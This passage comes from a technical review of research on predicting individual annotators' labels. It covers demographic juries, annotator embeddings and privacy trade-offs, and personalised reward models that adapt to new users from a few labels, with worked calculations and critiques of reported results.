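The error of 0.61 depends on annotator embeddings, which a new user doesn't have. The model's error with groups alone, 0.81, is a better guide to its error for new users. Jaggi and colleagues' best text-only model later did better on the same dataset, with an error of 0.75 and no information about the annotator.

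#### How the jury reaches a verdict

A moderator fills twelve seats by specifying characteristics, for example six women and six men, with a given mix of races. The system then:

- draws annotators at random from the dataset to fit the seats;
- predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve;
- repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.

The median limits the error when the model badly misjudges a few jurors, but not when it makes the same mistake about most of them. The system also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently, and where each juror falls within their group. Gordon and colleagues include these displays partly to discourage the ecological fallacy, since they show disagreement within a group.

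Eighteen moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch designed juries, and Gordon and colleagues analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the text-only classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments where the decision was reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

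The moderators' choice of jurors may not account for all of the 13.6%, because the comparison also changed the model. When the jurors were the people who had rated a comment, Jury Learning predicted their average rating better than the text-only classifier, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. Some decisions would presumably have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators. Running such a jury through the same model would have shown how many.

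### Conflicting results on groups and individuals

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues ran the comparison that *Jury Learning* lacks. They took Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model, which has one head per annotator, and added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads. Their sample of the toxicity data had 5,002 annotators with about 22 labels each. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups, which kept the extra parameters but removed the link to real demographics.

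The group layers made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, macro F1 was 62.2 with heads alone, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

This is a good test of whether the groups helped this model, but the design limited how much they could help. The group layer is linear. If nothing non-linear comes between it and the annotator's linear head, the two are equivalent to a single linear head, so the group layer adds no predictions that the head couldn't make alone. It could help only by letting members of a group learn from one another's labels. But each member's head still starts from its own random weights, so the layer has no direct way to pass on that, say, older people tend to flag more. A penalty that pulled each head towards a group average would pass on such tendencies. Orlikowski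 and colleagues say that the result does not refute the usefulness of demographics, and that single attributes may be too coarse.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same dataset. They gave RoBERTa each comment along with a few sentences describing the annotator. The description could include demographics and survey answers, such as which sites the person used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem.

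| Information given with the comment | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics reduced the error by 0.09, just as groups did in Jury Learning, while IDs increased it.

However, the model may have used the descriptions partly to recognise individual annotators. The dataset had no annotator IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. They also split the data by comment, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data. The assigned IDs should have made annotators even easier to recognise, but language models often handle arbitrary ID numbers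 badly, as Deng and colleagues found when they added them to the text.

Some of the differences may also be noise. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model only the annotator's gender, the error was 1.0, compared with 0.88 for text alone. A useless feature should barely change the error, so a rise of 0.12 suggests that results varied considerably between training runs.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added demographic groups to a model that could already tell annotators apart, while Fleisig and colleagues' model had no annotator ID that it could use well. Personal features can help a model without a useful ID even if they add nothing to one that already distinguishes annotators. Neither study shows whether these features help with new people.

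### Tests on new people

*Beyond Demographics*, the 2025 study that introduced the instance and annotator splits, is the most direct test of that question. Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets in which people rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The combined data had 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on 21,632 texts. The researchers converted each annotator's age, gender, race and education to a common format.

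They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on four kinds of input. One had only the text, and the others added the annotator's attributes, an ID number or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and compared its average macro F1 with that of the text-only version.

| Added to the text | Known annotators, new texts | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Small but consistent gain | Negligible gain |
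| ID | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
| Attributes and ID | About the same as ID alone | Negligible gain |

The ID could not help with new annotators, but attributes could have, because the training data included other people of the same age, gender, race or education. A smaller experiment with another language model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern for known annotators on the two tasks it covered.

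#### Rare profiles as IDs

Attributes helped only with known annotators, and Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that this was because a rare combination of attributes was acting as an ID. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a male Pacific Islander aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less. Every training label with the second description came from that one man, so the model could learn his habits and apply them when the description appeared again in the test, without learning anything about Pacific Islanders.

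Attributes improved predictions most for annotators whose profile nobody else shared. For annotators with the most common profiles, where the model could only have learned about the group, attributes gave no consistent or substantial gain.

Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possibility, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgement more strongly. If so, their attributes would matter, but the model would still have nobody else to learn from, so the result for a new user with a rare profile would be the same.

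#### What the null result rules out

The number of people limits what a model can learn about groups, however many labels each person gives. In the test on new annotators for the intimacy task, the model trained on 182 people, but the attributes allow more than 1,000 combinations. If people's flag rates varied as in the earlier example, 91 men and 91 women with 48 labels each would be enough to estimate the gender gap to within about two points. The average for a group of ten people would typically be off by about five points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against large effects of broad groups on these tasks, but weak evidence about small groups.

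Macro F1 can also miss real differences, because it scores only the rating the model chooses. In the example with men and women, the ten-point gap never changed the best guess. The lack of improvement therefore does not rule out modest differences between groups.

### Separate experts for demographic groups

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that earlier models failed to learn group differences because they passed everyone through the same network. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks of which only a few handle each input. It joins embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into a vector x, and a gate gives each expert a weight:

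p = softmax(Wx + b)

The model keeps the two or three experts with the largest weights and predicts the rating from the weighted sum of their outputs. It can therefore use different experts for people from different groups. A penalty keeps the annotator and demographic embeddings close to a common distribution, which is a form of shrinkage.

The table shows how well DEM-MoE did against five other models, including Jury Learning and a version of Llama given demographics. Xu and colleagues compared errors separately for each attribute, such as race or age. A profile is a distinct combination of attributes.

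| Dataset | Annotators per profile | Labels per profile | Annotators shared by training and test | Result for DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 6.8 | 213 | 40% | Best on every attribute |
| Offensiveness | 1.5 | 74 | 92% | Best on all but race |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.2 | 16 | 87% | Best on all but gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 1.7 | 85 | 91% | Tied for best on gender and education |
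| Safety | 2.6 | 897 | 85% | Worse than Llama |

Xu and colleagues suggest that DEM-MoE needs enough labels for each profile. That explanation fits the table poorly, since the model did badly on the dataset with the most labels per profile and well on the one with the fewest. (They give 44 labels per profile for politeness, but they seem to have swapped the label counts for politeness and offensiveness.) Their other explanation, that demographics predicted ratings least well on the safety data, fits better.

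On four of the five datasets, most test annotators were also in the training data, and many had a demographic profile that nobody else shared. DEM-MoE also has an embedding for each annotator, so its success on those datasets doesn't show that it learned about groups. Toxicity is the most interesting case because most of its annotators were new and each profile was shared by several people on average. But Xu and colleagues did not test DEM-MoE without demographics, so its advantage could come from the rest of the design. When they scored new annotators separately, they averaged the ratings for each text, and predicting an average is easier than predicting one person's label.

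They also found that different groups used different experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the training loss includes a term for how differently groups use the experts.

To fill gaps in the data, Xu and colleagues asked language models to rate texts in the role of people with particular demographics, and added these synthetic labels to the training set. This helped on offensiveness and safety, but not on the doctor–patient conversations. Randomly chosen roles helped more than roles selected to represent a range of demographic profiles and rating habits. This suggests the benefit came mainly from more labels for each text, not from better coverage of groups.

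### Attitudes and past writing

Demographics are only indirectly related to most judgements. Being older may change someone's experience of the internet, which may change their view of insults, which affects how they rate a comment. Each step weakens the link. Suppose age correlates at 0.3 with an attitude, the attitude correlates at 0.5 with ratings, and age affects ratings only through the attitude. The correlation between age and ratings is then 0.15, so age explains about 2% of the variance in ratings, while the attitude explains 25%. Asking about the attitude directly should therefore predict ratings better than asking about age.

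Some evidence suggests that people's values, attitudes and survey answers are more informative than their demographics. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Davani and colleagues, which found that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) cite work by Jiang and colleagues on sexist texts, where attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. In Jaggi and colleagues' experiments, survey answers reduced the error more than demographics did in all four models.

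Other results are less clear. Fleisig and colleagues found that survey answers and demographics did equally well. In Xu and colleagues' doctor–patient data, a simple regression gave trust in doctors a coefficient of 0.61, compared with 2.53 for age group and 1.54 for gender, even though trust ought to matter when people rate doctors from the patient's point of view. This ranking may be misleading, because coefficients are hard to compare across attributes with different numbers of categories.

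#### Past writing as a user representation

A person's past writing may reveal attitudes that surveys did not cover. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues tested this in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), using a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole". The dataset has about 210,000 of these verdicts from 13,000 commenters, whom the researchers treated as annotators.

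The simplest method encodes a person's other comments as vectors and averages them. It requires no training for that person, so it works for anyone who has written something. A second method, priming, puts a random sample of the person's comments before the text to be labelled. A third trains a classifier to predict who wrote a comment, then represents each person by the authors it predicts for their comments. People who write alike should get similar representations. The table compares these methods with using an author ID.

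| Representation of the person | New situations: accuracy | New situations: macro F1 | New people: accuracy | New people: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past comments | 66.5 | 56.2 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Priming with past comments | 69.6 | 52.9 | 70.2 | 41.2 |
| Predicted authors | 68.4 | 56.1 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| Author ID | 66.7 | 55.0 | 84.3 | 81.1 |

Most of the performance on new people does not depend on information about them, since even the ID model, which had none, reached a macro F1 of 81.1. It was trained on other people's verdicts on the same situations, and most new people presumably agreed with those verdicts. Averaging a person's past comments raised the score by 2.1 points, which is a fair estimate of what the writing contributed. This gain is small, but Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no gain from demographics for new people.

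The past comments also include the person's replies to other situations on the same forum. The researchers removed the phrases that state the verdict, but a comment that explains why a poster was selfish still reveals it. The gain may therefore come partly from past labels that can be inferred from the comments, and writing on unrelated subjects might be less useful.

For new situations, the gain over using an ID was only 1.2 points, and every method was less accurate than always answering "not the asshole", which is right 71% of the time. Priming failed on new people, where its accuracy of 70.2 and macro F1 of 41.2 are exactly what a model gets by giving everyone the more common verdict.

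Plepi and colleagues also report that personalisation helps more when the conflict is between relatives than between strangers or co-workers. With averaged comments, macro F1 was 65.7 for family conflicts and 59.2 for distant relationships. But the gap was almost as large with an author ID (64.5 and 58.9), and they did not test a text-only model on this task, so family conflicts may simply be easier to judge.

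### Accuracy against privacy

Attributes such as race and sexual orientation are sensitive, and combining them makes people easier to identify. Privacy therefore conflicts with accuracy, because the rare profiles that help a model recognise a known annotator could also help someone work out who that annotator is. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover annotators' attributes or link their records to other data. They suggest telling annotators about this risk and investigating differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about a single person.

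Collecting demographics is hard to justify for known users. In Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 study, an arbitrary ID improved predictions more than demographics did, and an ID reveals nothing about the person by itself. Demographics would be more valuable for new users if they improved predictions, but the same study found almost no benefit. However, true demographics did improve Jaggi and colleagues' most accurate model.

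A few well-chosen questions may predict a person's labels as well as full demographics do. Fleisig and colleagues got an error of 0.79 with full demographics and the same error with just three facts about each person: their race, which kinds of social media they used, and whether they saw online toxicity as a problem. Survey answers alone did equally well, without asking about race. However, a designer who wants to know whether a comment offends the people it targets still has to know who belongs to that group. Gordon and colleagues' juries also require demographic information, because moderators use it to choose jurors.

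Indirect features don't remove the privacy problem either. Fleisig and colleagues note that the social media someone uses may be related to their age. Past writing can reveal much more. Plepi and colleagues searched people's comments for phrases such as "I am a woman" and for the shorthand "[32F]", meaning a 32-year-old woman. This simple search found a gender for 42% of the commenters. A company that stores past comments may therefore hold the sensitive information it decided not to ask for.

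## Adapting to a new user by fitting a few weights

Demographics and past writing have done little to improve predictions about new users, so a system needs some labels from a new person to personalise for them. Ten labels are far too few to train an output layer with 769 weights. But the system can do most of its learning beforehand, on other people's labels, and then estimate only a few weights for the new user. Much recent work on this idea concerns personalised reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that preferred answers score higher, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to choose among its answers. A personalised one scores the same answer differently for different users.

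### Choices between two answers

The label in this work is usually a choice. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model converts scores into the probability of each choice:

P(y ≻ y′ | x, u) = σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, r_u is user u's reward function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability is 0.5 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.73 with a one-point lead, and 0.88 with a two-point lead. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on people's choices.

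The same method works for ordinary classification. A toxicity filter, for example, replaces the difference between two scores with the score of one comment plus a constant c_u for each user, p(toxic | x, u) = σ(r_u(x) + c_u), which adds one more number to fit per user.

Comparisons are a harder test of personalisation than ratings. If a user adds the same constant to every answer's score, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so a strict person and a lenient person with the same taste make identical choices. Learning how strict each person was gave an easy gain in the rating experiments, but on comparisons a personalised reward model can beat a shared one only by learning each person's taste.

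### One step of fitting

The shared idea is to learn K base functions from many people, freeze them, and fit only K weights for a new user:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_{u,k} φ_k(x, y)

Each base function φ_k scores an answer differently, and w_{u,k} is how much user u cares about that score. The weighted sum of these scores is the dot product used in recommender systems, with item factors that a neural network computes from the text.

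Suppose there are two base functions, which happen to measure how detailed an answer is and how formal it is. A new user starts with weights (0.5, 0.5). They choose an answer that scores one point higher for detail and one point lower for formality than the answer they reject, so the feature difference is (1, −1). The weighted difference is zero, and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.50. One step of gradient descent adds

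step size × (1 − probability of the choice) × feature difference

to the weights. With a step size of 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.25, −0.25). The weights become (0.75, 0.25), the score difference becomes 0.5, and the predicted preference rises to 0.62. A choice that the model already expected would have moved the weights less.

If the user makes two more choices of the same kind, one step on each takes the weights to (0.94, 0.06) and then (1.09, −0.09). The model now predicts that this user slightly dislikes formality, based on three choices in which the more detailed option was always the less formal one.

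Fitting the weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. But if there are more weights than labels, some set of weights will usually reproduce every choice. Doubling those weights makes the model more confident in the same choices, which lowers the loss again, so the weights can grow without limit. Every method must therefore constrain the fit in some way.

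Four methods show the main options. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) fits the weights by logistic regression to give a reward-feature model (RFM). *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed nearly the same design, but requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) skips the fitting and averages the vectors of like-minded users. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which also learns the starting weights for a new user.

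| Method | Learned beforehand | Fitted for a new user | Support labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Base functions (often 32) | All the weights, without constraints | 1 to 90 |
| LoRe | Base functions | Weights that are non-negative and sum to one | About 4, 9 or 50 |
| CoPL | Vectors for training users and answers, and a reward model that uses them | Nothing; the new vector is a weighted average | 8 or 16 |
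| Meta Reward Modeling | Two base functions and the starting weights | The weights, in one gradient step | A few dialogues, or 50 |

### More labels or more people

Base functions that come from a small group may miss what matters to everyone else. Barreto and colleagues analyse this with a PAC (probably approximately correct) bound, which limits how large an error can be with a stated probability. Suppose m raters give n labels each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average loss on these labels and its average loss over the whole population is at most

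(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_w/n + V_b))]

where g = ln(2/δ). V_w is the variance of the loss among one rater's labels, averaged over raters. V_b is the variance between raters in their average loss. The bound assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, which Barreto and colleagues ensure by capping and rescaling it.

More labels per rater reduce only the contribution of V_w, because V_b is not divided by n. With a fixed number of raters, some error therefore remains however many labels each one gives. Adding raters reduces the whole error, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The table shows these effects for δ = 0.05, V_w = 0.04 and V_b = 0.01.

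| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.044 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 0.010 |

Spreading 3,000 labels over 1,000 people instead of 100 cuts the bound by two thirds, while collecting unlimited labels from the original 100 hardly changes it. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a different person.

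Designers can't follow that advice literally when a model adapts to each user. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of weights as part of the model, so each rater has to supply enough labels to fit their weights and at least one more to score the result. If a designer plans to ask new users for ten labels, each training rater must supply at least eleven. The formula is also limited to a model chosen in advance. When training picks the best of many models, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models it could have picked, and that number is larger when the models can distinguish between users.

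In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy for new users rose as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100, with about the same number of labels from each. Training raters affect predictions for new users only through the base functions they help the model learn. In Sarumi and colleagues' experiments, the gain in small groups depended more on labels per annotator than on the number of annotators. But they tested known annotators, whose own labels train their own parameters, so this result may not apply to new users.

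### Restraining the fit

Barreto and colleagues describe no penalty that would pull a new user's weights towards the average, and in their results, fitting the weights to only a few labels gave worse predictions than ignoring the user's labels. They simulated 500 new users and compared an RFM that had 32 base functions with a shared model that ignored who was judging. The shared model was right 62.6% of the time. The RFM was right 54.8% of the time with one support label, 57.5% with three and 58.9% with five. It overtook the shared model only at ten labels, with 70.5%.

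#### Limiting the weights

LoRe's constraint limits how far the weights can move. In the worked example, the third choice moved the weights to (1.09, −0.09), but under LoRe they could go no further than (1, 0). The predicted preference for that kind of answer could then never exceed 0.73 unless training gave the base functions a wider range of scores.

The constraint also limits which preferences LoRe can represent. It rules out negative weights, so a base function that rewards detail can't also represent a preference for brief answers. LoRe needs another base function that rewards brevity. Training may well produce one if enough training users like brief answers, but an RFM would need only one base function for both tastes.

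#### Averaging like-minded users

CoPL (Collaborative Preference Learning) starts from a graph that links each training user to the answers they chose or rejected. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each user's vector from the vectors of their linked answers, and each answer's vector from those of its linked users. CoPL suits a sparse annotator-item matrix because two people who never judged the same answer can still get similar vectors if a chain of other people connects them.

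When a new user arrives, CoPL finds the training users who chose at least one of the same answers and takes a weighted average of their vectors. Each training user's weight is exp(γ/κ), where κ is a constant and γ is the sum, over the new user's choices, of the log-probability that the training user would have made the same choice.

Suppose there are two such neighbours, Ann and Ben, κ is 1, and the model gives each label the new user chooses a probability of 0.8 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. After one label, Ann's weight is 0.57 and Ben's is 0.43. After eight, the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is (0.8/0.6)⁸, or about 10, so Ann's weight is 0.91. This is Bayes' rule, with each neighbour equally likely at the start to be the one the new user resembles. The estimate begins near the neighbours' average and moves towards the best match as labels accumulate, as in partial pooling.

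Choi and colleagues compared this weighted average with two simpler ways of placing a new user who had given 16 labels. The weighted average scored 61.6% and a plain average of the neighbours scored 59.9%. A vector fitted to the 16 labels by gradient descent scored 59.2%, no better than the plain average. CoPL's weakness is that new users must label answers already in the graph, because answers that nobody else has judged have no neighbours.

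#### Learning where to start

Meta Reward Modeling adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a model's starting parameters so that a few gradient steps fit them to a new task. Meta Reward Modeling treats each user as a task. Cai and colleagues put 10% of each training user's labels in a support set and the rest in a query set. Training alternates between two loops.

- The inner loop starts from the shared weights w_0 and takes one gradient step on a user's support set: w_u = w_0 − α∇L_support(w_0).
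- The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights w_u predict the same user's query set, and changes w_0 to reduce that loss: w_0 ← w_0 − β∇Σ_u L_query(w_u).

The outer loop differentiates through the inner step to measure how changing the starting point, w_0, would change the loss after adaptation. It also updates the base functions. For a new user, the system runs only the inner step.

The learned starting point plays the same role as the population average in shrinkage. For example, the earlier user flagged four of five comments when the group average was 0.30. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the labels, the gradient at w_0 = 0.30 is 5 × 0.30 − 4 = −2.5. A single step of size 1/15 gives 0.30 + 2.5/15 = 0.47, the same estimate that the Beta prior gave. The outer loop would also learn the starting point of 0.30 when every annotator has the same number of support labels,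 because the population's average rate is then the starting rate with the lowest squared error on the query labels.

The step size takes the place of the prior's strength but doesn't adjust to the number of labels. With a prior worth ten imaginary labels, the right step is 1/(n + 10), which is 1/15 for five labels and 1/60 for fifty. A fixed step of 1/15 on fifty labels, forty of them flags, would produce an impossible flag rate of 1.97.

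Cai and colleagues' settings seem to keep a new user's weights very close to their starting values. They took one inner step with Adam, an optimiser whose first step normally changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The learning rate was 0.001 on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences. If Adam worked in the usual way, each of a new user's two weights changed by about 0.001, which is hardly any personalisation unless the base functions give very large scores.

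On PRISM, the full method correctly predicted 64.9% of new users' choices. In an ablation, Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights independently, without a learned starting point, and accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the 64.2% of a model with no personalisation. Staying close to weights that suit everybody may therefore explain much of the method's advantage over LoRe.

#### Giving hard users more weight

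A starting point that minimises the average loss may suit typical users and fail unusual ones. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's query loss L_u by

σ((L_u − τ)/γ)

where τ is a threshold, here the median loss in the batch, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. They set γ to 0.5. If two users have losses of 1.0 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.7 and their weights are 0.65 and 0.35. This moves w_0 away from the plain average and towards people whom the model predicts badly.

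Unusual taste and careless labelling can both raise the loss, so some of the extra weight goes to noise. That may be why a moderate emphasis worked best. Raising the threshold so that only the hardest 10% of users were above it, instead of half, lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst-predicted users.

On PRISM, the objective raised accuracy for new users from 64.5% to 64.9%, and for the worst-predicted tenth of them from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both gains are smaller than the variation between random splits.

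Bad luck could produce a score of 38%, which is below chance, even if the model did not have these people's tastes backwards. Cai and colleagues tested on only half of each PRISM user's roughly six dialogues. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had ten test choices, measured accuracy for the worst tenth of users would still be about 37%.

### Results for simulated users

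Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, whose choices follow a formula. Researchers can create thousands of them and know exactly what each one prefers. The table gives accuracy for new users. The LoRe results are from its most diverse setting, and the CoPL results are from the smaller of two language models. The tasks differ, so accuracies can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

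| Method | How the simulated users differ | Support labels | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Like or dislike each of 13 features | 1 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| RFM | Same | 5 | 62.6 | 58.9 |
| RFM | Same | 10 | 62.6 | 70.5 |
| RFM | Same | 30 | 62.6 | 76.6 |
| RFM | Same | 90 | 62.6 | 79.0 |
| LoRe | Mixtures of ten existing reward models | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| CoPL | Two groups with different priorities | 8 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
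| CoPL | Four groups with different priorities | 16 | 55.7 | 61.6 |

Barreto and colleagues' 13 features include an answer's length, its share of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Most of the gain came from the first 30 labels, although the 99% confidence interval for the result at 30 is about eight points either way. These users never contradict themselves, so perfect accuracy is possible in principle, but the RFM was still wrong about a fifth of the time with 90 labels.

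LoRe's result is a best case. Bose and colleagues gave each simulated user non-negative weights that sum to one and scored answers with the weighted sum of the ten reward models, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The comparisons were also easy, because each was between the user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of eight.

In the two-group test, CoPL's modest overall gain came with a larger gain on the pairs where the groups disagreed. Choi and colleagues scored these pairs separately from the ones where the groups agreed. For known users, the shared model was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs and 49.9% of the disputed ones, which is no better than chance. On the disputed pairs, CoPL came close to a model that was given each user's group, and it lost no accuracy on the agreed pairs. But every simulated user fit neatly into a group, so these tests can't show how well CoPL works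 for someone who doesn't.

### Results for real people

The evidence for this approach is much weaker with real users, and most of it comes from two datasets. PRISM records which chatbot answers people from 75 countries preferred, with about six usable conversations per person. The Reddit TL;DR dataset records which of two summaries of a post a worker preferred. It has 40 workers with enough labels, and Bose and colleagues used 20 for training and 20 as new users.

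Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe and several other methods alongside their own, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. VRF represents a user by a mean and a variance instead of a single set of numbers. Each support label contributes an estimate, weighted by its certainty, and the variance falls as labels accumulate. Training also penalises user distributions that lie far from a learned population distribution.

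The table shows accuracy for new users in three separate studies. The TL;DR results use base functions trained on 150 labels from each training user.

| Dataset | Study | Shared model | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | LoRe |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | LoRe |
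| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |

Neither rerun reproduced LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, which would be remarkable given that new users supplied an average of only 3.9 labels. In both reruns, LoRe scored slightly below the shared model. Lee and colleagues used a different and fairly small language model, which might explain their lower score, but Cai and colleagues followed the original procedure and used the same kind of text embeddings. LoRe also scored below the shared model in Lee and colleagues' rerun of the simulated test, with 88.6% compared to 90.5%.

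On TL;DR with 50 support labels, LoRe's advantage fell from 2.4 points to 0.6 in both reruns. Shrinkage theory predicts this pattern for a weakly regularised method, which should hurt performance with four labels and help modestly with fifty.

Cai and colleagues report slightly higher scores for Meta Reward Modeling, 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on TL;DR, when it uses embeddings from a newer reward model. The table lists its scores with the older embeddings because most of the competing methods used those. With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling gained 0.7 points over the shared model on PRISM and 1.3 on TL;DR. VRF gained 1.4 and 2.0 points over its own shared model.

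Lee and colleagues also tested how much the learned population distribution contributed. When they replaced it with a standard bell curve centred on zero, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 61.6% to 60.3%, close to the shared model's score. For simulated users it fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. This is good evidence that pulling estimates for new users towards other people's actual tastes works better than pulling them towards an arbitrary point. When they varied the number of support labels on PRISM from one to nine, VRF's lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single label.

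VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the shared model. Personalisation may not explain all of this improvement, because VRF also moves its predictions towards 0.5 when the base functions disagree about a pair. That would reduce overconfidence even if everyone had the same weights.

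The gains may be small partly because people largely agree about which answer is better. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of answers that were meant to differ only in how well they met one person's stated needs. Without any information about the person, the best general model picked the right answer for 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal needs and general preferences. Their human raters also scored the right answers somewhat higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5 on average compared with 4.4 for the others. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it doesn't test adaptation from a few labels.

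### When a taste lies outside the base functions

All methods that fit weights assume that a new user's taste is a weighted sum of the base functions. The taste of someone who objects to jokes about nurses, as in the earlier example, breaks this assumption if no base function responds to such jokes.

A missing base function can also distort the rest of the profile. Suppose that this user rejects an answer because of a nurse joke, and that the answer is also less formal than the alternative. Fitting can only adjust the weights on existing features, so it raises the weight on formality. More labels would eventually correct that weight if the jokes appeared equally often in formal and informal answers, but the model would still have no way to represent the user's objection to the jokes.

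Most simulations can't test the assumption because they build it in. In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, each new user had a 65% chance of liking any given feature, while the training raters had a higher or lower chance. The RFM lost some accuracy, though much less than the shared model. But both groups judged answers by the same 13 features, so the new users had no tastes foreign to the training raters.

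Barreto and colleagues came closer to a real test by using existing reward models as stand-ins for people. They trained on all but one of these models and treated the one left out as a new user with 50 support labels, repeating this for each of eight models on one dataset and ten on another. The omitted model's preferences did not have to lie within the span of the others. The RFM matched or beat the shared model in most cases. However, each reward model reflects the averaged preferences of many people, which smooths away the individual quirks that base functions are likely to miss. The researchers expect the RFM's advantage to be larger with real individuals, but it could be smaller if more of those individuals' tastes lie outside the span.

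Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the base functions have to come from a model trained with information about who gave each label. They took the 1,024 features inside the shared model and fitted new weights on them for each user. With ten labels, accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the shared model's 62.6% and well below the RFM's 70.5%. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how people differ. That is plausible, because training on everyone's pooled choices does little to preserve features on which opposite tastes cancel out. But this version also fitted 1,024 weights from ten labels, while the RFM fitted only 32, so the number of weights may partly explain the gap.

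On PRISM, which contains data from real people, Cai and colleagues found that two base functions did slightly better than one and that adding more made no noticeable difference. People's tastes in chatbot answers might differ in only a couple of ways, but it is equally possible that a few labels and one small gradient step aren't enough to make use of more base functions.

A researcher could test these explanations on the TL;DR data, because each worker labelled thousands of pairs. They could use a thousand of one worker's labels both to fit that worker's weights and to train a full personal model, then compare the two on the remaining labels. If the full model were clearly better, the base functions would be missing something about that worker's taste. If the two were equally good, the small gains for new users would more likely come from too few labels or from how much people agree.

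## Adapting to a new user from examples or a written description

The methods in the previous section calculate a few numbers for each new user. A large language model needs no such fitting, because it can take information about the user as part of its input. The information is usually either some of the user's past labels, which researchers call in-context examples, or a short text about what the user values. This invented prompt uses examples:

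```
Predict how this person will label the last comment.
Comment: "That film was bloody awful." Label: not toxic
Comment: "Anyone who prays is an idiot." Label: toxic
Comment: "Only a fool believes in heaven." Label:
```

This one uses a description:

```
This person tolerates swearing and blunt criticism
but objects to insults about religion.
Predict how they will label this comment:
"Only a fool believes in heaven." Label:
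```

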